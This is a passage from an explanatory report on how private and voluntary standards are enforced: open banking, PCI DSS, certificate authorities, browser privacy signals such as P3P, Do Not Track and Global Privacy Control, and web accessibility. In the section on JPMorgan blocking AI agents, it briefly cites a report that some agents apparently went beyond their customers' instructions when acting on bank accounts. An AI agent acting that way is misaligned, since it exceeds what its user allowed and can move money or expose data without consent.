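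Then in July JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told aggregators that it planned to charge them for customer data. Later that month the CFPB changed course again, asking the court to pause the case and promising to revise the rule instead of abandoning it. It cited "recent events in the marketplace", according to American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* The law firm Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that lobbying by aggregators and app companies, alarmed by the fees, was at least partly why.

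The CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025 with 36 questions. Goodwin's *Nearly 14,000 Voices Weigh In* (2025) puts the number of comments at 13,989. Fees got most of the attention, but the CFPB's question about who qualifies as a consumer's representative may matter more. The statute defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of" one, where "agent" means someone legally authorised to act for another person. If only people like trustees and guardians qualify, a customer could still download her own data, but a budgeting app would have no right under Section 1033 to collect it for her.

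On 29 October 2025, before the CFPB could answer, the judge halted the compliance dates and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, according to Yahoo Finance's *Consumers urge CFPB to protect data in open banking plan* (2025). The judge found that the banks would probably succeed in showing that the rule exceeded the CFPB's powers and was "arbitrary and capricious". PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that an appeal is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule. The April 2026 deadline therefore passed without anyone having to comply.

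The CFPB had hoped to finish the rewrite by the end of 2025. That December it was reportedly considering an interim rule that would skip public comment, but after securing more funding it reportedly returned to the normal procedure, according to the law firm Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*. In August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, noted that such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days and often much less. The 90 days ran out in November with no sign that the CFPB had published the text. More litigation is likely whatever the proposal contains. Experts in Berry (2026), *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, expected either the banks or the app companies to sue, depending on the fees.

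FDX holds federal recognition until January 2030 under a rule that the CFPB has called unlawful and cannot enforce. A bank that follows the FDX standard gains evidence of compliance with requirements that currently bind nobody. The standard still works as well as before and companies can keep using it, but for now the legal pressure to adopt it has gone.

### Who pays for the requests

JPMorgan's case for fees rests on the number of data requests its systems receive. Only 13% of them came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Many of the rest apparently came from apps refreshing their data under a permission the customer gave once, when opening the account. The CFPB estimates that 100 million people nationally account for 50 billion to 100 billion attempts to access data, or roughly 500 to 1,000 a year each. That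 is one to three a day, which also suggests heavy background use, since few people check a budget that often.

The banks' trade groups add that APIs cost money to build and secure, and that other industries routinely charge for them. The CFPB had acknowledged these costs. The Financial Technology Association, the American Fintech Council and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the statute already prohibits fees like JPMorgan's, and that such fees would reduce competition.

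JPMorgan's planned fees were probably not meant only to recover costs. The bank reportedly planned to charge payment companies the most. When a shopper pays directly from a bank account rather than with a card, the bank loses card fees, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the higher rates may be intended to discourage such payments. JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute had also raised a consumer protection concern, since direct payments can carry fewer protections than card payments. If a fee depends on whether an app competes with the bank's cards, rather than on how much work its requests create, it is closer to a tax on rivals than a way to recover costs.

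In June 2026 the CFPB was reportedly considering a compromise that would allow charges only for requests beyond a free allowance. Suppose each customer comes with 150 free requests a year and each further request costs a tenth of a cent. An app whose users check their balance twice a week makes 104 requests per customer and pays nothing. An app that refreshes four times a day makes 1,460 and pays for 1,310 of them, which comes to $1.31 per customer, or $1.31 million a year for a million customers. This would charge for background traffic while leaving ordinary use free, which seems reasonable, but the effect depends on the size of the allowance and the price. With an allowance of ten requests, apps would pay for nearly all use.

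JPMorgan signed a new agreement with Plaid, a large aggregator, in September 2025 without waiting for a rule. The agreement "includes a pricing structure". The companies didn't publish the terms, but they said Plaid's existing customers would see no change in their contracts or prices. Other banks and aggregators have continued to negotiate their own contracts, which cover liability, security, service levels and audit rights as well as fees. A standard format settles little by itself, because JPMorgan could follow the FDX standard fully and still set a price that drives a small app out of business.

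### Britain and the European Union

The UK dealt with access and format together. In 2017, after investigating weak competition in retail banking, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest current-account providers to fund a new body to write a common API standard, and to adopt that standard. The banks had to open their accounts to authorised companies free of charge, so banks and companies did not bargain over format or price. The system went live in January 2018.

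The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which took effect in the same month, mandated access but not a format. Banks had to let licensed companies read payment accounts and start payments when the customer agreed. They could not require a contract, which in practice ruled out most fees. Detailed security rules that followed in 2019 let a bank either build an API or open its customer login to third parties that identified themselves. Groups of banks then wrote several competing API standards, so a company working across Europe had to support more than one.

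By July 2024 the British system had 10 million users, about one in seven people. The American figure for 2022 was 100 million, closer to three in ten, and the CFPB noted that US usage far exceeded that of some other countries even per head. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the American one includes people who handed over a password, but the gap makes it hard to argue that Americans needed a mandate before they would share their bank data. The British order created a common and safer way to share it, at the largest banks' expense. In the United States, apps adopted an unsafe method before there was a mandate, and so much data sharing now runs through private contracts that the companies on both sides have something to lose from any new rule.

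### JPMorgan turns away AI agents

The same argument now extends to AI agents. On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. He cited security risks, and the agents affected include Meta's Muse, according to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes other large banks imposing their own restrictions. JPMorgan has also blocked some credential-sharing services, which pass a customer's login details to an agent. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their customers' instructions, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026).

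PYMNTS sees a repeat of the fight with Plaid. The two cases are closely alike because an outside company reaches the account with the customer's permission and the bank wants to set the terms. The stakes are higher with an agent because it can pay bills as well as read balances. Even if it had taken full effect, the 2024 rule wouldn't have settled the matter, because it required banks to share the information needed to start a payment but left the payment itself to other rules. FDX's recognition likewise concerned access to data and gave nobody the right to operate a customer's account.

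Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the bans to test existing consumer protection law in court. JPMorgan may let some agents in before then. PYMNTS describes the bank's ban as applying to "unvetted" agents, which leaves room for agents the bank has approved. In the Plaid dispute, access came through a private contract that set a price for it.

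## Payment card security and web certificates: private rules backed by exclusion

JPMorgan could set terms for Plaid because Plaid needs access to its customers' accounts. Visa and Mastercard have similar power over shops that need to accept cards, and they use it to impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of security requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. No US federal law requires shops to follow it. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write the standard, and ATM Marketplace's *Retailers to FTC* (2016) reported that representatives of those networks governed the Council. The Council doesn't enforce the standard. Each network decides who must comply and runs its own enforcement, according to PCI SSC's *Does the PCI Security Standards Council enforce compliance?*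 (2012).

### From the card network to the shop

A shop has no direct contract with Visa. *Paymentech v. Landry's* (Duncan, 2023), a US appeals court ruling, explains how Visa's rules still apply to it. The network signs contracts with two kinds of bank, issuers, which give people cards, and acquirers, which process payments for shops. Its rules, including PCI DSS, are part of those contracts, and the acquirer includes them in its own contract with the shop. If the shop breaks them, the network charges the acquirer. Whether the acquirer can recover the money depends on its contract with the shop.

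Larger merchants face stricter checks. According to Visa, a merchant with more than 6 million Visa transactions a year files an annual report prepared by an approved outside assessor, or by its own staff if a company officer signs it. Smaller merchants mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire, although Mastercard requires some mid-sized ones to use a certified assessor.

After a suspected breach, the checks become much tougher. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) gives the company three calendar days to report the breach. If Visa then demands a forensic investigation, the company has five business days to hire an approved investigator that hasn't worked for it in the past three years. The investigator reports directly to Visa. Missing a step can cost the company's bank up to $100,000.

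The losses from the breach itself can be far larger. Between May 2014 and December 2015, hackers got into the payment systems of Landry's, an American restaurant, hotel and casino company, and exposed about 180,000 cards. The investigator found that Landry's hadn't required two-factor authentication for remote access and had shared an administrator password without regularly updating it. Visa charged the acquirer, JPMorgan Chase, about $12.5 million. Mastercard charged it about $10.5 million, then took off about $3 million on appeal. Chase sued Landry's for the remaining $20 million, roughly $111 a card, and won. An appeals court upheld the ruling in February 2023. The networks keep only a management fee from such charges and pass the rest to the issuers, which have to refund fraudulent charges and replace cards.

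Not every merchant ends up paying. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* describes the case of Spec's, a retailer that had also broken PCI DSS before it was hacked. Its payment processor withheld $6.2 million of the retailer's card takings. Spec's sued and won, even though it had promised to cover the processor for violations of network rules.

A merchant with a 1% chance each year of a breach on the scale of Landry's has an expected penalty of $200,000 a year, which justifies a fair amount of security work. The bank has less reason to care, because once the merchant has agreed to cover the penalty, the bank loses money only if the merchant can't pay.

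### How many companies comply

The best public record is Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, which draws on audits by the telecoms company's security consultants and five other firms. The assessors examined companies at an interim check some months before the annual assessment, and nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier annual assessment.

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls not in place |
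|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In Verizon's earlier reports, the share of companies failing the interim check fell from 92.5% to 88.9% and then 80%, according to Digital Transactions. Verizon partly blames the 2023 result on the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with about 35 companies in 2022 and 65 in 2023, and Verizon doesn't claim that they represent all companies.

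Full compliance is a harsh measure. The version of PCI DSS then in force had 252 detailed requirements. If a company kept each one in place 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 252 at once only about 8% of the time (0.99 to the power of 252). The last column of the table is therefore a fairer guide, and it shows companies missing about one control in twenty. The controls they miss are mostly upkeep. Regular security testing had the lowest rate of full compliance every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 38.5% of companies failed the check on whether they had run their vulnerability scans. Transit agencies likewise had trouble keeping timetables current after publishing them.

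Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, blame low compliance on weak penalties. They cite trade sources that put fines for non-compliance at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Their comparison of PCI DSS's 32% compliance rate with 87% for the EU's data protection law and 92% for the US health privacy law is unsound. They had no direct compliance figures for the two laws, so they estimated them from the number of penalties, counting fewer penalties as more compliance. By that method, a regulator that never issued a fine would have 100% compliance. They argue more convincingly that penalties are weak because the acquirer polices its own paying customers and doesn't want to lose them. They write that a shop can go on taking cards even when both it and the bank know about a violation.

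### The retailers' complaint

Retailers and politicians have objected to the standard for most of its history. In March 2009, the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing titled *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2009). The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, suggested that the card companies had written the rules to shift blame to retailers, according to CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009). Some retailers called the standard too expensive. Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, didn't think the standard was worthless but wanted to end the "myth" that complying with it made a company secure, according to Dark Reading's *House subcommittee hearing highlights rift between retailers, credit card firms over PCI* (2009). Verizon's consultants later similarly wrote that many companies installed the required controls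 and then stopped checking whether they worked.

The Council agrees that passing an audit isn't the goal. In PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), its technology chief said compliance measures a company's continuing success in protecting data, and argued that the standard does help businesses that maintain it. Its defenders can cite Verizon's investigations of nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that none of the victims was fully compliant at the time.

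Luck can't explain that, because if compliance made no difference and only 7.5% of companies complied, the chance of finding no compliant company among 300 victims would be less than one in a billion. But hindsight could explain much of it, because an investigator checking a hacked company against 252 requirements will nearly always find a lapse. This matters for the cost complaint too, because Visa may waive its charges if the investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach, and on Verizon's figures hardly any victim would qualify.

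The retailers' case about who should pay is weaker than it looks. When a shop's poor security exposes cards, the issuers bear the cost of cleaning up, but the shop could have prevented the breach. Charging the shop gives it a reason to improve its security. The retailers have a better argument about who decides, because the networks write the rules through the Council, judge whether a breach qualifies for charges, set the amount and hear the appeal.

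### Who vouches for a website

Web certificates rest on a similar private system, but with much stronger enforcement. When somebody opens their bank's website, the browser has to make sure it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It relies on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites. The process works like this:

1. The bank creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one.
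2. The bank proves to the authority that it controls its web address, for instance by placing a file there that the authority has specified.
3. The authority issues a certificate, a small file that ties the address to the public key, and signs it.
4. The browser checks that the signature traces back to an authority on its built-in list, and that the site holds the matching private key. If either check fails, it shows a warning instead of the page.

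Since a browser accepts certificates from any authority on its list, a careless authority can endanger sites that never dealt with it. For example, a criminal who got a certificate for a bank's web address from that authority could impersonate the bank.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the Baseline Requirements that the authorities must follow. These rules cover how to validate applicants, what certificates contain, how to protect keys and how to run operations securely, according to AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. In practice, browser makers can impose a change even after losing a vote. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate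 to 398 days. A few months later, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer, and the authorities had to comply.

### How Entrust lost its place

Over several years, Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, issued certificates that broke the rules and was slow to fix the problem. *The Entrust distrust* (Nelson and Rowley, 2024), written for the rival authority DigiCert, explains that an authority in this position should say openly what happened and revoke the faulty certificates. The Baseline Requirements allow at most five days for revocation. But revoking a certificate forces a customer to replace it in a hurry, so an authority that wants to keep its customers happy is tempted to wait. *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024), from Sectigo, another rival, lists "extremely delayed revocations" among Entrust's failures.

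Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an account of Entrust's problems in May 2024. In late June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress, as quoted in Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust*. Google set the cut-off at 31 October and later moved it to 11 November. Apple chose 15 November and Mozilla 30 November.

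Google reduced the harm to Entrust's customers, who had done nothing wrong. Chrome continued to accept certificates from before the cut-off, as *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024) reported, so no website stopped working overnight. Chrome identified these certificates by their timestamps from public logs, which outsiders can also search for an authority's mistakes. Customers still had to find another supplier, and AppViewX's *Key Lessons To Learn From Entrust Certificate Distrust* (2024) noted that they had less than four months to do so. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

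Google had already withdrawn trust from Symantec in 2018, when Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, so even large authorities were at risk. An authority that could lose its entire certificate business has a strong reason to revoke certificates on time, even if doing so upsets a few customers. Entrust delayed anyway, possibly because it didn't believe the browser makers would withdraw their trust.

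### When a gatekeeper can enforce a rule

Exclusion works only if the violator has no practical alternative. A certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly useless, and most shops have to accept Visa. But a single shop that refuses AI agents loses sales to competitors that accept them. Companies that serve many websites come closer to being a single point of access. Cloudflare filters traffic for a large number of sites, and the card networks have written their own protocols for agents that buy things.

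Exclusion also works only if the gatekeeper can detect violations. A browser checks a website's certificate on every visit, but a card assessor comes once a year, and smaller shops assess themselves. AI agents that appear to be their users are harder to police than websites or shops.

The gatekeeper's interests also matter. Browser makers lose users if browsing becomes unsafe, and they earn little from any one certificate authority, so their interests are fairly close to the public's. An acquirer's interests are further away. Suppose a shop takes $50 million a year on cards and its bank keeps 0.3% of that. Expelling the shop for poor security would cost the bank $150,000 a year, and most of the benefit would go to other banks. JPMorgan's ban on outside agents easily meets the first condition, since nobody else can let an agent into a JPMorgan account. It is less clear that JPMorgan's interests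 match the public's, because some of the companies it shuts out compete with it.

Shops have found few ways to discipline the card networks. Landry's tried to sue Visa and Mastercard directly and lost. The National Retail Federation, the main American retail lobby, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator, that PCI DSS is "not voluntary", according to Out-Law's *US retailers challenge how payment card data security standards are set*. In 2016 it asked the FTC to investigate the Council for possible antitrust violations. The federation also wanted an open process or, failing that, a neutral body such as the American National Standards Institute to take over, as American Banker's *More than Ten Years On, Merchants Still Hate PCI* reported. The FTC had already ordered nine audit firms to explain how they assess companies, though Ropes & Gray's *FTC Launches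 Study of Assessment Process* (2016) noted that the agency gave no reason for the study. The Council still writes the standard. It set up a task force on e-commerce rules in 2025 after feedback, according to PCI SSC (2026), but this consultation does not give shops a vote.

Browser makers face somewhat more discipline. Users can switch browsers for free, and the companies discuss certificate authorities' failures in public, where anyone can check the reasoning. Apple and Mozilla also made their own decisions about Entrust, and disagreement from them would have been awkward for Google. But Google runs its own certificate authority, so it can gain from a rival's expulsion. If it expelled a rival for that reason, the rival's main recourse would be a competition regulator or a court, and its customers would probably have left long before either ruled.

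## Browser privacy signals: P3P, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

A browser can check a website's certificate by itself, but it can't see what the website does with a visitor's data on its servers. Since 2002, engineers have tried three times to let people state a privacy preference once, in the browser, instead of on every site. Each attempt relied on websites doing something that could cost them advertising money, so all three faced the restraint problem, in which a company that follows a rule on its own loses out to those that break it.

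Companies usually track people between websites with cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser so that it can recognise the visitor later. A newspaper's page often contains code from advertising companies, which can set their own "third-party" cookies. An advertising company with code on both a newspaper's site and a shoe shop's site can recognise the same person on both.

### P3P: a privacy policy in code

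W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in April 2002. Cover Pages (2002) described it as a standard set of multiple-choice questions about a site's privacy practices. Sites answered in a file that browsers could read. When a site set a cookie, it could also send a compact policy, a short series of codes summarising what it did with the data. `TEL` meant that the site used the data for telemarketing, `TELo` that it did so unless the person opted out, and `FIN` that it collected financial information.

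Versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer read these codes. By default, the browser blocked any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy. It also blocked third-party cookies whose policies contained a combination of codes meaning that the site collected identifying information without giving people a choice. It accepted all other third-party cookies.

Microsoft was a gatekeeper, and its filter helped P3P spread. But Internet Explorer only looked for bad combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check that the required ones were there, so a meaningless policy passed.

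Many websites took advantage of this. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in about 34% of them. About 98% of the faulty policies got past Internet Explorer's default filter. Amazon's consisted of one made-up code, `AMZN`. Facebook's had been `HONK` in 2009. The study traced one faulty policy, found on 2,756 sites, to Microsoft's own support website, which recommended it as a workaround when the browser blocked cookies in framed pages.

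Some of the errors were probably typing mistakes, such as swapped letters, and a few companies that hosted many sites accounted for a large share of them. If each web domain counts only once, the error rate falls to 24%. A stricter format check would have caught `HONK`, but it would have accepted a false policy written in valid codes. An author on the O'Reilly technology blog had recommended a valid string of codes that would get past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites were using it. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of them. Half had no readable privacy policy that the researchers could find, and none of the other half's policies matched the codes.

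The browser blocked cookies from sites that truthfully declared an objectionable practice but accepted them from sites that sent nonsense. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a binding statement to consumers. The FTC could act against deceptive policies, but by 2010 it had not brought a case over a machine-readable one. W3C stopped work on the next version, *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues, 2006), and formally retired it in 2018.

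### Do Not Track: a request without an agreed meaning

Do Not Track (DNT) was much simpler. A person ticked a box in the browser, which then added one line to every request it sent:

`DNT: 1`

A Do Not Track value of 0 meant that the user accepted tracking, and if the user hadn't chosen, the browser sent nothing. The researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype of the signal in 2009. At the time, people who objected to tracking needed a separate opt-out cookie from every ad network and lost them all whenever they cleared their cookies, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising. The FTC called for a do-not-track system in 2010. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

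Deciding what a website should do on receiving a Do Not Track signal was harder. W3C set up a working group in 2011. The group's final text, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across several contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. A context is whatever one party controls, or several parties control jointly. PPC Land's statement that the group never resolved what "tracking" meant is therefore not quite right.

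Under this definition, a shoe shop could remember which shoes a visitor looked at, but an ad network couldn't use that visit to choose the advert she saw on a newspaper's site. A company that openly owned both a search engine and a video site would count as a single party, so it could combine her data from the two. That would have favoured large companies over independent ad networks, which probably made agreement harder. The definition left open what compliance required. The group set out those requirements in a separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), but a site could claim to follow other rules instead.

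Meanwhile, Microsoft had turned DNT on in the express setup of Windows 8 and Internet Explorer 10. The specification required the default to be off so that the signal would reflect the user's deliberate choice. In September 2012 Roy Fielding, who worked for Adobe and co-edited the specification, changed the widely used Apache web server so that it ignored DNT from Internet Explorer 10. Apache dropped the change a month later, and Microsoft turned the default off in 2015.

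Advertisers had a reasonable complaint about browsers turning Do Not Track on by default. Suppose 10 in every 100 people would turn it on if asked. If the browser turns it on for everyone, a website receives 100 signals and can't tell which 10 reflect a real objection. An "off" default has the same problem in reverse. Because most people keep the default, those who send no signal include some who would object but never opened the settings menu.

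The cost of compliance also depends on how many visitors send the signal. Suppose a site earns $10 a year from each visitor it tracks and $6 from each one it doesn't. With 100 visitors, respecting the signal costs the site $40 out of $1,000 if 10 of them send it, and $380 if 95 do. A company might accept the smaller loss to protect its reputation but refuse the larger one.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the US advertising industry, left the working group in September 2013. It argued that the group had failed to define tracking, the harm it wanted to prevent, or the effect of a user's choice. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to the closing notice (Jia, 2019). In emails with Fielding about how to word the reason, W3C's Wendy Seltzer had suggested saying that too few sites were willing to adopt the specification.

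No reliable count exists of the sites that honoured DNT, partly because a site could keep collecting data without any visible sign. The specification addressed this by having servers answer each signal with a one-letter status, including `D` for disregarding it, but PPC Land reports that almost nobody deployed this part of the standard. The indirect evidence suggests that few sites complied. LinkedIn said in a notice that it didn't respond to DNT because the standard wasn't commonly adopted. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in February 2025, saying that many sites ignored it.

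A California law in force since 2014 required sites to disclose how they responded to DNT, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. Germany's consumer federation sued LinkedIn over such a notice, and in 2023 a Berlin court found it misleading, because EU law lets people use automated means to object to data processing. The court barred the statement but didn't order LinkedIn to honour the signal, and LinkedIn appealed.

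### Global Privacy Control: the same request with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC), announced in October 2020, also adds one line to each request:

`Sec-GPC: 1`

Global Privacy Control (GPC) has no setting to signal consent. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining GPC*, it also asks for less than DNT did, requesting only that a site not sell or share the person's data or use it to target advertising elsewhere. The California Consumer Privacy Act already gave Californians the right to opt out of the sale of their data, so GPC gave them a quick way to use it. PPC Land lists California as the first state where the signal became binding, in January 2021, followed by Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control*, finds that over half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws require or recommend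 honouring such signals.

CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, is revising its rule on these signals. Its *Proposed Text* (2026) sets out what a business that sells or shares data must do. Suppose a woman with GPC turned on visits a recipe site that passes data to ad companies. The site must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for her browser and, if it knows who she is, for her personally. It can't demand her email address first. The signal overrides any earlier consent she gave to tracking on that site, although the site may tell her about the conflict. Since January 2026 the site must also confirm to her that it has honoured the signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners give this confirmation so confusingly that the confusion might be deliberate.

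Under one large exception in the law, the site may still send her data to a service provider, a contractor that has agreed not to use it for its own purposes.

### Fines

California's attorney general brought the first important case in 2022 against the cosmetics chain Sephora, which paid $1.2 million for ignoring GPC, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. The health site Healthline later paid $1.55 million in a case that cited data sharing after users had sent the signal. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, Cooley reported. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the attorney general alleged that Disney had failed to treat GPC as a valid opt-out, and that its opt-out form stopped Disney's own advertising but not its sharing of data with outside ad companies.

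CalPrivacy brings its own cases. PlayOn Sports, which runs a platform for high school sports, paid $1.1 million, according to Venable's *As Olympic Buzz Cools* (2026). The law firm White & Case noted that its violations included failing to honour opt-out signals. In November 2026 the vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986. Polaris had ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button still triggered a Meta tracking pixel, an invisible one-dot image whose loading reports the visit, according to De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026). Polaris paid Minnesota a further $150,000 after a joint investigation, according to Cookie Gate's *Opt-Out Verification Rules*.

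California's 2026 fines for all types of violations of its consumer privacy law had reached $17.1 million by October, according to Clym's *Most privacy cases against businesses share one problem* (2026).

### How many sites comply

Researchers can send the GPC signal and watch how a site reacts. Many sites keep a consent string, a short code that the ad companies on the page read to see whether the visitor has opted out. If the string doesn't change when GPC is on, the site has probably ignored the signal.

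In August 2022, only 12% of the sites in one sample respected GPC. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, found 44% in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024, but they used a different sample and a different way of deciding which sites the law covered. Their percentages also exclude the roughly two-thirds of data-selling sites that had no consent string or similar marker. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025. The opt-out was registered by 46.6% of sites with the ad industry's older consent string and 47.2% of those with the newer one. Hausladen and colleagues had found only 15% for the newer string in April 2024.

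Even when a site registers the opt-out, the choice may not reach the ad companies. Aziz and Wilson identified 577 advertisers whose scripts ran during their tests, and 401 of them never read GPC or either consent string. After an opt-out, whether by GPC or another method, 57% to 64% of sites with tracking pixels loaded fewer of them, but only 5% to 7% loaded none. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal under the service provider exception, but outsiders can't tell because the contracts are private.

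WebXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, reported worse results in 2026. It visited more than 7,000 sites and found that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026). Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for operations. These replies have some merit because the audit relied heavily on cookies, and California law doesn't restrict setting them. WebXray also sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations. Its figures are therefore weaker evidence of lawbreaking than the consent strings, which record the opt-out directly.

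The fines are small relative to the amount of non-compliance. Hausladen and colleagues' April 2024 sample contained 1,946 sites that carried a consent string or similar marker but didn't fully opt users out. Spread across those sites, the $17.1 million in fines would average about $8,800 each. If an untracked visitor costs a site $4 a year, as assumed earlier, a site with more than 2,200 visitors sending GPC would save money by ignoring the signal. The real average is lower, since the fines cover other violations and many more sites. However, regulators are more likely to target large companies, and they also make those companies change their practices.

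### Why Global Privacy Control did better

Advertisers' two main complaints about DNT, that Microsoft turned it on by default and that it lacked a definition of tracking, don't explain why it failed. Microsoft had stopped turning it on by default by April 2015, and a specification that defined tracking reached W3C's testing stage that August. Sites still didn't adopt DNT in the more than three years before the W3C group closed. The dispute may have destroyed trust by then, and the Digital Advertising Alliance hadn't accepted the group's definition. But if the default and the definition had been the main obstacles, adoption should have picked up at least a little.

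The best evidence for the effect of law comes from how companies treat people in different states. Senator Ron Wyden complained in August 2026 that many businesses ignore GPC when a visitor's IP address suggests she is outside a state that requires it, according to MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026). The company, the signal and its definition stay the same from state to state, and only the legal duty differs. Where Wyden is right, the companies can comply and do so because they have to, though some companies do extend the opt-out to states with weaker laws.

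A law that nobody enforces does much less. P3P policies were legally binding statements, and thousands of sites sent false ones. GPC had been binding in California for about a year and a half when researchers found 12% compliance. The higher figures came after the Sephora settlement, but the sample changed, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

California's privacy act also defines "sale" and "sharing", and a court can decide borderline cases. The W3C group, by contrast, needed companies with opposing interests to agree on what tracking was, and any of them could leave. Advertisers were right that a company needs to know what it is promising, and Gilbert reports that questions remain about how far a GPC opt-out reaches. The industry has also done some of the compliance work, since its own standards body wrote the consent strings.

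Advertisers won the argument over default settings for DNT but lost it for GPC. The California rule accepts a signal if the browser makes its meaning clear, either in its settings or in public statements. This seems to allow a privacy-focused browser to send GPC without asking each user. The DNT specification had a similar exception for browsers that people choose for their privacy features, but companies could avoid the signal by declaring it invalid, which the California rule doesn't allow.

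From 1 January 2027 another California law, AB 566, will require every browser to offer an opt-out signal. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already do. Apple has added GPC to a test version of Safari, but Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found it switched off by default, behind a vaguely labelled checkbox in the advanced settings. Honouring the signal will stay cheap for sites if few people find the checkbox, but if many do, sites will lose more by complying, and current fines may not be enough to make them do so.

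Weak detection probably explains much of the remaining non-compliance. Regulators can see whether a site changes its consent string, and just under half of sites comply by that measure. They can't easily see what an ad company does with the data afterwards. The law made the consequences of getting caught worse, but most sites are still unlikely to be caught.

AI agents make detection harder. A browser can attach GPC to every request, but an agent booking a trip may pass the traveller's name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) found that 14 of 29 AI products documented a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. The researchers, who include GPC specification co-author Sebastian Zimmeck, built prototypes that send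 a person's opt-outs with each call from one agent to the next. They caution that forwarding a preference, or receiving an acknowledgement, doesn't prove that the recipient has complied.

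## Web accessibility: a respected standard that most sites fail

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to build web pages that people with disabilities can use. Outsiders can't easily see what an ad company does with someone's data, but anyone with a free checking program can find pale grey text or an unlabelled button on a web page. Governments in the United States and Europe have also written WCAG into law. Yet about 96% of the most popular home pages fail it, which suggests that weak detection is not the main reason companies ignore a standard.

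### From principles to a test

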